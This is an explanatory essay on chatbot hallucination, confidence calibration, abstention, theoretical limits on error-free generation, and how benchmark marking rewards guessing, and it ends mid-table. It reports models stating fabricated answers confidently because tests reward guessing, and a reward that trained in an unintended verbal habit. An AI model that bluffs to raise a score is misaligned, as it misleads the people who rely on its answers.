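# Can chatbots' errors be corrected, and how far should people trust them meanwhile?

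## What chatbots get wrong, and what calibration and trust mean

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. People use chatbots to write software, look up facts and get advice on their health. Much of what chatbots produce is good, but some of it is entirely made up. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 11 November 2025 in which researchers asked three leading chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude described an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange whose supposed name doesn't fit the letters. All three were wrong. The Production Guild of Great Britain has those initials. None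 of the chatbots said that it didn't know or asked where the abbreviation came from, as a sensible human assistant would have.

### Confident falsehood and erratic behaviour

Such an answer is usually called a hallucination, meaning a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) traces the term to machine translation researchers, who used it for fluent output that didn't match the source sentence, and finds that there is still no agreed way to measure hallucination. Some classifications use the word more broadly, for any departure from a document the model has been given. By that definition, a chatbot hallucinates if it reads that the Eiffel Tower is 1,083 feet tall and answers "1,083 metres". The debate over whether hallucination can be cured is mostly about the simpler case, in which a model says something false about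 the world and gives no sign of doubt.

Erratic behaviour is a different complaint, about conduct that shifts without good reason. A chatbot may change its answer when someone repeats the question, start to flatter, or take on a new character from one version to the next, even if nothing it says is false. Late in 2025 users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar, and OpenAI looked into the chatbot's verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including a reply that called ovens "filthy little goblins" but may still have given sound advice on cleaning one.

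The two failures can occur together. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong, when asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers behind the PGGB question. Each date was a hallucination, and the switching between them was erratic. Fixing one failure doesn't necessarily fix the other, since a model that gave the same wrong date every time would be consistent but no more accurate.

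In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently AI agents perform. Agents are models that carry out tasks with tools instead of only replying. The researchers ran each agent five times on the same task and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. All 15 models they tested, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, scored poorly, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again.

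### How training makes a chatbot

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT’s goblin problem* quotes OpenAI's example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first the model fills the gap more or less at random, but after millions of sentences it has learnt what usually goes there. Nothing in the collection is labelled "true" or "false", as OpenAI points out, so the model learns what people tend to write. That is enough for spelling or closing a bracket, because the rules show up everywhere, but not for a stranger's birthday, because no pattern leads from a name to a date. The model can still always produce a date, because it has learnt the form that birthdays take.

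Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers give the model sample conversations to imitate, collect ratings of its replies, and reward the kinds of reply they want. In the reward-based part, called reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, a scoring rule grades each one, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics, a computer can grade an answer by comparing it with a known solution. For tone or helpfulness, the grades have to come from more subjective judgments, such as human ratings.

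A model trained in this way gets better at whatever the score measures, which need not be what its developers intended. For example, OpenAI trained ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful language. When the company audited that reward, it found that in 76.2% of the datasets the reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. More surprisingly, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in replies where nobody had asked for the Nerdy style. OpenAI thinks the model's own goblin-heavy answers were included in the examples for later training, which reinforced the habit. This is a company's account of its own product, and outsiders can't rerun the audit. Still, OpenAI tracked the habit during training both with and without the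 Nerdy instruction, which is the right comparison for showing that a reward in one setting had changed behaviour in another.

### Holding back an answer

A model that lacks an answer can abstain by saying "I don't know" or asking for more context. A single error figure isn't enough to describe a model that can abstain, so researchers use two. Coverage is the share of questions the model attempts, and selective risk is the share of attempted answers that are wrong. With C right answers and E wrong ones out of N questions, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives coverage as (C + E)/N and selective risk as E/(C + E).

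OpenAI has published results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Both measures can be calculated from these results by division.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 48% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 76% |

o4-mini gave slightly more right answers than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong three times out of four. GPT-5-thinking-mini left half the questions unanswered and made about a third as many errors, though more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong. Which model is better depends on how much the person asking needs an answer to every question. A missing answer is only a nuisance in a pub quiz, and in a dosage calculation it is much safer than a wrong one.

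It would be a mistake to praise a model simply for making fewer false statements. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) observes that withholding answers at random also brings the number down, without improving a single decision. Suppose someone suppressed half of o4-mini's answers by tossing a coin. False answers would fall from 75 to about 37 in every hundred questions, coverage would halve, and selective risk would stay at about 76%. Abstention shows some skill only when the answers a model keeps back are worse than the ones it gives. A fair comparison therefore holds coverage equal and asks which model has the lower risk. (A model that never answers makes no errors whatever, and its selective risk is undefined, since there is nothing to divide by.)

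### Calibration and discrimination

To decide which answers to withhold, a model needs an estimate of how likely each one is to be right. One way to get this is to ask the model for a percentage. Calibration is how closely that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a model gives 100 answers with a stated confidence of 90% and 72 are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 18 percentage points, so it is overconfident.

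A chatbot's stated confidence varies from answer to answer, so researchers usually report an expected calibration error. They group the answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a chatbot gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 20 (50%) right. The gaps are 15 and 10 percentage points, and the weighted average is 13.

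A good calibration score can be of little use. If a model says "70%" after every answer and is right 70% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but someone with time to check three answers out of ten would have no idea which three to pick. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this as the standard reason for measuring more than calibration, as do Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) in *CALIBER*.

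Discrimination is how well a confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. If the right answer has the higher score in 18 of them, the AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86. A perfect signal scores 1, while pure chance scores 0.5, as does a model that always reports 70% confidence.

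A model can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and gives 99% confidence when it is right and 95% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is about 98%, so it is overconfident by 28 points. But anyone who noticed the pattern could catch all the mistakes by checking every answer marked 95%. People need calibration to know how far to trust an answer, and discrimination to know where to look for errors. Progress on one is poor evidence of progress on the other. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but that discrimination on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, had not, and had got worse in some of the newest models.

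The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It averages the squared difference between each stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The model that always says 70% scores 0.21. The model that says 99% or 95% scores 0.27, because its overconfidence raises the score more than its better separation lowers it.

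The timing of the model's percentage also matters. Finlay and colleagues distinguish a model's confidence before it reasons, which concerns its chances on that sort of question, from its confidence afterwards, which concerns the particular answer it has reached. A model might reasonably give 40% at the outset and 95% once it has found a solution that checks out. The early figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to attempt a question, and the later one for judging a finished answer.

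### Trust and reliance

The standard terms for describing how people use a machine's answers are older than chatbots. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on how people work with equipment such as autopilots and factory controllers. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person does, such as leaving the autopilot on or sending a letter that a chatbot drafted. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, because workload, time and self-confidence also affect it. For example, a tired clerk with forty documents to get through may use a summary that she doesn't much trust.

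People sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when their navigation system malfunctioned and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to language models. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output or handing over a decision one should have kept. The paper's example is the lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a model had made up. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Both terms describe what people do, regardless of how they feel about the system.

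Lee and See advise that people's trust in a system should match what it can do. They call this calibration, a term also used for how well a model's stated confidence fits its accuracy. Low trust in a poor system can therefore be well calibrated. They also want trust to have resolution, meaning that it should change when capability changes. Someone who trusts two chatbots about equally has poor resolution if one errs three times as often as the other. Finally, they want trust to be specific to particular functions at particular times. For example, a person might trust a chatbot to shorten a paragraph but not to supply a date of birth.

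People often confuse trust with reliance. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all of them in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", and put the figure at 70–80% for information that has to be correct. This is a sensible way to behave but an odd description of trust in Lee and See's sense, because a chatbot doesn't become more accurate when the question stops mattering. Reliance, meaning how much a person checks before acting, should vary with the stakes.

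Matching trust to capability is harder with a chatbot than with an autopilot. An autopilot has a limited set of modes, and a pilot can learn what each does. A chatbot will take any question, and Ibrahim and colleagues worry that this versatility creates an illusion of competence at everything. It may give one person's birthday correctly and invent the next person's in the same assured tone. To decide how far to trust each answer, a user would need to know which kind it is, and a confidence signal with good discrimination would provide that information.

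### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether training and oversight can correct these failures. One view is that some false answers will always remain, because no model can answer every possible question correctly. Another, which Kalai and colleagues defend, is that models give confident guesses because developers score them in ways that reward guessing, and that different scoring would train them to decline to answer when uncertain. A third is that reliability has to come from outside the model, from human reviewers and other checks that catch errors before they do harm. These views are partly compatible. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fresh from pretraining must get some facts wrong, but they deny that a finished chatbot has to answer when it is uncertain.

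The other dispute is over what people should do meanwhile, since they already use chatbots. How far they should trust a system can depend on the job. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent succeeding on 90% of its tasks and failing unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

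## The view that some false answers cannot be removed

Some researchers hold that no amount of training will stop chatbots from stating falsehoods. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from a real language model, whatever its design, its training data or the wording of the question. People defend this view with three arguments that are easy to confuse, and a good reply to one may not answer the others. The first, which is statistical, is that even clean training data mentions many facts too rarely for a model to learn them. The second comes from the theory of computation, where mathematicians have long known that no single program can solve every problem. The third is that today's models make errors because they are designed to write one small piece of text at a time.

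### Why writing a true statement is harder than judging one

Kalai and colleagues build the statistical argument on a comparison between writing a statement and judging whether a statement is valid. A model that can write can also judge, because it assigns a probability to every possible text, and one can treat a very low probability as a rejection. A model that turns out to be a bad judge must therefore be a bad writer too. The researchers express this as an inequality:

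error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Every plausible text on a subject belongs either to V, the set of valid texts, or to E, the set of errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each set. The error rate is the probability that the model generates a text in E.

The misclassification rate is the share of items a model gets wrong on an imaginary test. Half the items are valid statements from the same source as the training data, and half are errors drawn at random from E. The model accepts statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and rejects the rest.

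The last symbol, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the texts it would pass and how often those texts appear in the source of the training data.

Suppose, for example, that the model has no information about a stranger's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date, including the right one, falls below it and is classified as an error. This misclassifies all the valid items in the test and none of the errors, for a misclassification rate of 50%. No date passes the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

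The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half of the test. They are weighted equally, so each false statement that the model wrongly passes accounts for only 1/(2|E|) of the test. But the model passed it because its probability was above 1/|E|, so its share of what the model writes is more than twice as large. Valid statements that the model wrongly rejects also add to its errors, because a calibrated model has to give its rejected texts, as a group, about as much probability as they have in the training source. The valid texts in that group can account for little of this probability, since each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

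This matters because pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The usual training objective penalises a model more when it gives less probability to the texts in the collection. If the model gives too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, raising all their probabilities by the same small factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would reduce the penalty. Training searches for improvements of this kind. Since δ is the slope of the penalty as that factor changes, δ is zero once training has minimised the penalty.

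Some evidence suggests that real models behave this way. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This calibration isn't quite what δ measures in the inequality. A small δ is a weaker requirement, since even a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero.

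### Facts that appear only once

The inequality matters most for facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern and so keep the misclassification rate high. Estimating how often a model will get birthdays wrong requires knowing how many of the ones it might have to state were missing from its training data.

Kalai and Vempala use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will invent facts. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 are of species she has seen only once, Turing's method estimates about a 20% chance that the next bird will be of a species new to her. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in a training collection indicates how much the collection has missed. Kalai and Vempala apply this to trivial posts about who ate what, where and why, such as a post about a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If half of these posts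 appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it writes.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They call the share of training examples whose question appears just once, with an answer, the singleton rate. With N training examples, and with probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

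Here |E| is the number of wrong answers available for each question. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and there are a billion examples, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each. A calibrated model will then give a false birthday at least 19% of the time, even if every statement in its training data was true. With a million examples, the correction for N grows to about 12 points, so the bound is much weaker for small training sets. The researchers also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible. They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship.

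Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't eliminate false answers. A model that imitates the text will say "I don't know" about as often as the people in it do, but not necessarily when the model itself lacks the information.

The bound makes few errors about country capitals unavoidable, because almost every capital appears many times in the training data and the singleton rate is near zero. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. They have been notorious, however, for inventing references to books and articles, even though the bound should not make these errors unavoidable either, since authors, libraries and other writers all repeat the titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles alongside everything else. They also find no statistical reason for mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules. The bound therefore explains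 only some of the falsehoods that people complain about, and it gives no reason to think the others are permanent.

The result also does not show that a finished chatbot must hallucinate, and Kalai and Vempala warn against reading it that way, despite their paper's title. In 2025 OpenAI gave a counterexample, a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can supply the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system never states a falsehood, so by the inequality it must have a large δ, which means it can't imitate ordinary text well. It doesn't need to, because post-training is meant to turn an imitator of text into something else. On this account, false answers originate in pretraining, but their survival in finished products has more to do with how developers score chatbots.

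However, the counterexample is nearly useless as a chatbot, and it doesn't show how many useful answers a better chatbot would have to give up.

### Questions chosen to defeat every model

The argument from computability applies regardless of how often a fact appears in the training data. Xu and colleagues imagine a simplified world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, supplied by a function f. A model hallucinates in this world if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently from f. They then use diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor developed in the nineteenth century to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.

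Begin with any family of models that a computer could list one after another, counting each stage of training as a separate model. All current language models belong to such a family. Next, list all possible questions. Now draw up a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. The corner of such a table might look like this:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
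| Model 0 | **yes** | yes | no |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | no |
| Model 2 | no | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal. Each model here gets two questions right and one wrong. If the table continues forever, model number i will always get question i wrong. So no model in the family can match f on every question, even though a computer can calculate f.

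One mistake per model would hardly matter, so Xu and colleagues strengthen the construction. For questions with many possible answers, they set the correct answer to question i to one that none of models 0 to i gives. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every question after it. The same reasoning works for a single model if the list contains only its own stages of training. They conclude that a model can't eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own work. Combining several models doesn't eliminate them either, because the combination is also a model and the proof applies to it.

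The proof is sound, but it relies on choosing the correct answers after looking at the models' answers. It shows that for any family of models, there is some possible set of facts that all of them would get partly wrong. The facts people ask about, such as the chemical symbol for gold, were not chosen that way, so they may be nothing like the facts in the proof. Xu and colleagues argue that their conclusion applies to real chatbots because the simplified world in the proof is part of the real one. This shows that no model is right about every conceivable question, but not how often a doctor or a student will get a false answer.

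They name some less artificial problems. One is to list every string of n letters in a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 the list has more than a thousand trillion entries, and a model whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n cannot produce the whole list once n is large enough. Another is to decide whether some of the numbers in a set add up to a given total. The claim that such models cannot solve this problem in every case depends on P ≠ NP, the widely held but unproved assumption that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Others are questions of logic that no program can settle in every case.

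But being unable to solve a problem is different from giving a false solution. Under the paper's formal definition, any departure from f is a hallucination, so "I don't know" would count as one. In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues accept that a model can refuse any number of questions without hallucinating. They also accept that their theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information from outside its training examples, such as from a search engine or database. Chatbots can do both, so these exemptions are large.

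### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still have an error rate close to zero. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If a model is wrong about every question from number 21 onwards, its users would get a wrong answer about once in a million questions.

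Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, use this idea to answer Xu and colleagues. They accept the diagonal argument and prove a slightly stronger version of it, but they also prove that, with enough good training data, a suitable method can make the probability of hallucination as low as one likes, whatever the correct answers are. They argue that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the training method, not the diagonal argument.

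Their own method is deliberately crude. It memorises every question and answer in the training data, repeats the stored answer when a question recurs, and returns a blank for anything new. Long questions are rare, and with enough data nearly all the short ones will have appeared, but the amount needed is enormous. There are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters using 26 letters and a space, and the proof requires the training data to cover almost all the strings up to some such length. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method could do much better without making assumptions about language. The proof also assumes that the training answers are always acceptable and that users ask the same mix of questions as appeared in training.

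So this is a good reply to the claim that computability makes frequent errors unavoidable, but it doesn't show how to build a reliable chatbot. It is also consistent with the singleton bound, because memorising works once the collection has covered nearly everything people ask, and a high singleton rate is a sign that it hasn't.

### Staying right by saying less

Theorists have also studied what a model must give up to stop making errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, model this as a game. An adversary secretly picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a list of candidates. The valid strings can be thought of as true statements. The adversary reveals them one at a time, and after each one the generator must produce a new string, without learning whether its attempts are valid.

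Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that a player in this position often can't work out which language the adversary picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the generator can still always reach a point after which everything it produces is valid. It does this by limiting what it produces. Suppose there are two candidates, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. As long as every example has had an even length, the generator can't tell which candidate is right, but it can safely produce strings of even length because they are valid in both. If there are infinitely many candidates, it may have to keep narrowing its output in this way, until it produces only a small part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a better generator could avoid this loss of breadth.

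Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most interesting lists of candidate languages, no generator in a broad class can produce everything valid and nothing invalid. The class includes every model that writes one token, or small piece of text, at a time. Roughly, if a generator could do both, the set of its possible outputs would be the language the adversary had secretly picked, and one could identify that language by testing strings against the generator. But Gold and Angluin proved that nobody can reliably identify the language for these lists, so no such generator exists. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extends the conflict between validity and breadth to all the formal definitions of breadth that theorists had used up to then.

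The proof assumes that the generator sees only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a generator that also sees examples labelled as invalid can achieve both validity and breadth for any countable list of candidates. Pretraining doesn't provide such labels, but human ratings of a model's replies can. The result therefore supports post-training as much as it shows a limit on what models can do.

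Researchers have since asked how much breadth a generator can keep if it doesn't have to cover everything. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) describes two measures, which give different answers. The first ranks the valid strings by importance and measures coverage over ever longer stretches from the top. By this measure, a generator that eventually stops erring can always cover half of the strings, which is the most anyone can guarantee because the adversary can present the other half first. The second measure is stricter. It requires good coverage in every large region, so a generator can't make up for neglecting one subject by being thorough about another. By this measure, the best possible guarantee can be anything from half down to nothing, depending on the candidates.

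A generator that has to meet deadlines may have to keep making occasional errors to cover much of a language. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) count a string only if the generator produces it before a deadline, with earlier deadlines for more important strings. They construct a list of candidate languages on which any generator that eventually stops making errors can end up covering a vanishing share of the language in time, however generous the deadlines. A generator that may go on making errors, at a rate that shrinks towards zero, can again cover half of the language in time, as long as the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to a string's rank in importance.

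The proofs about computability and breadth rule out a model that answers everything and never errs. They allow one that errs very rarely, or one that answers only when it has good grounds. The effect of lost breadth on users is less clear. Someone who asks for the date of a treaty wants one true answer, not a representative sample of all true statements. But users would notice if a chatbot stayed accurate by refusing every obscure question. None of these theorems establishes how many real questions it would have to refuse.

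### Whether the design is at fault

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Yann LeCun object more specifically to the kind of model that companies have chosen to build. Marcus has long argued that language models store statistics about words and keep no explicit record of the world to check a sentence against. LeCun's best-known argument, from talks he gave in 2023, is that small errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, an answer of 500 tokens would be right 61% of the time, and one of 2,000 tokens 14% of the time.

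The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model can't recover from a slip and that extra text only adds risk. A test that OpenAI describes suggests otherwise. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. R1 wrote far more text and was more accurate because of it. V3's difficulty was partly due to design, since a model may receive the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of as letters, but writing out the steps overcame that problem.

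Writing one word at a time isn't a statistical handicap in itself either. Kalai and Vempala point out that any set of probabilities for whole documents can be expressed as probabilities for each next word, so a next-word predictor could produce exactly the same text as a perfect author. They allow that limits on computation could still cause problems, as when a model begins a sentence it can't finish truthfully. OpenAI compares writing this way to human speech, which also comes out one word at a time.

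Some designs do force errors, however. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because it uses only the words "out of". If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", and the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much data it has. A model that used the whole sentence would not have this limitation.

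Current models may have subtler limits of the same sort. They are built from many stacked transformer layers. Kalavasis and colleagues cite a proof by Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou that a single layer can't combine two lookups, such as finding a book's author and then that author's birthplace, if there are too many possible books and authors. The proof covers only one layer, while a chatbot has many and can also write down the author's name before looking for the birthplace.

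Marcus's complaint about missing records is stronger than the argument from accumulating errors, and Kalai and colleagues partly share it. They think a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database would, which may be why models invent references even when the singleton bound does not imply that they must. Engineers can work around this weakness without finding new facts, which they could not do for a gap in the training data. Kalai and Vempala note that consulting a database of facts while answering can help a model, even if everything in the database was already in the training data.

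## The view that scoring teaches models to guess

A model fresh from pretraining invents birthdays because it imitates text whose facts it has only partly learnt. Post-training should stop this, but so far it has only reduced it. OpenAI published an explanation as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version by Kalai and colleagues in April 2026. Developers compare models by their scores on standard tests, most of which give a model that guesses a higher score than one that admits ignorance. If this is why chatbots bluff, people can address the problem by changing how the tests are marked.

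### Why a guess never loses marks

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it guesses 10 September, and no chance if it says "I don't know". A wrong guess loses no points, so over thousands of questions the small advantage of guessing adds up. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, because whatever the model believes about a question, at least one answer must have some chance of being the one the grader accepts. The proof assumes nothing about how the model works. A chatbot with a search engine faces the same choice whenever its search finds nothing useful.

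The OpenAI preprint compares two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. Model A indicates when it is unsure and never hallucinates, while Model B guesses instead. B will outscore A on any test with this kind of marking, so a developer who picks the higher scorer will pick B. Developers make many such choices, about data, design and training methods as well as finished models, and can end up favouring guessing without intending to.

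This is also why the researchers doubt that new tests for hallucination will help much. A model that stops guessing loses marks on nearly every other test its developer cares about. By contrast, one test may be enough to stop a chatbot from beginning too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its scores on other tests.

All this shows that marking schemes reward guessing, but not that they cause it. OpenAI itself says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. To show that marking schemes caused the guessing, someone would have to train the same model under two schemes and compare the results, which neither version of the paper does.

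### How popular tests mark "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used in four influential leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Several are multiple-choice exams without that option, and others compare a mathematical answer with the known solution. SWE-bench runs tests on a model's software repairs, so a model that reports it can't find the fault scores the same as one that submits a useless repair.

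The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a false answer that looks helpful. Automatic graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

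The researchers chose the ten benchmarks for their influence, but ten is a small sample, and one of the leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Another of the benchmarks comes from a collection of hundreds of tests, some of which do reward expressing doubt. For example, a test of social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing, asks who probably planted the bomb, and accepts only the answer that nobody can tell.

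Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, reports a calibration error next to its accuracy score. This doesn't remove the incentive to guess because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

### Putting a price on errors

The obvious repair is to take marks away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score of answering is

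p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), a threshold that Kalai and colleagues call t. The table shows what happens to a model that is 30% sure of its answer and one that is 80% sure.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at 30% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

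If wrong answers carry no penalty, both models should answer. At a penalty of 1 or 3, only the more confident model should answer, and at 9, both should abstain.

Giving credit for abstaining can produce the same behaviour as negative marks. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average, which is less than abstaining earns. The threshold for answering is again 75%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses another scale, on which a threshold of 85% means that a right answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. For any given threshold, the best decision is the same on both scales.

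The engineer C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between making errors and declining to decide as early as 1970, and several large exams, including India's entrance tests for engineering and medicine, have deducted marks for wrong answers. But as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes, an incentive to abstain doesn't give a model an estimate of how likely it is to be right. OpenAI is fairly optimistic that models can make this estimate, and argues that doing so takes much less computation than getting the answer. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, though OpenAI acknowledges that the task is harder for a model that knows a little.

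### Telling the model how it will be marked

Students taking an exam with negative marking are told about it in advance, but language models usually aren't, because researchers have tended to apply penalties only when adding up the scores. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the marking scheme in the question, which they call an open rubric. For example, the instructions might include a rule that a wrong answer loses 3 points, or that an abstention gets 75% credit. They want developers to add such instructions to the tests that already dominate leaderboards, instead of building more specialist tests.

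If a test hides its penalty for wrong answers, a cautious model scores best when the penalty is high and a bold one when it is low, so no imperfect model can be best under every penalty. Stating the penalty lets one model come first every time by adjusting how readily it answers. Developers also no longer need to agree on the correct penalty. According to the OpenAI preprint, even random thresholds would work, as long as the model can see them.

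The two small OpenAI models from the SimpleQA comparison show how much difference a sentence of instruction can make. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on the test again. With no mention of marking, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. The researchers then told both models that only right answers counted and that they should never abstain. GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini stayed at about 20%. The first result had made o4-mini look more knowledgeable, when it was only more willing to guess. (GPT-5-mini paid for its extra points in the usual way, as its share of wrong answers went from 20.8% to 76.7%.)

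### The four-model experiment

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In their mitigation, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and says "I don't know" otherwise.

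Each cell below gives the average score without the mitigation, then with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, L = 0 | Rule unstated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
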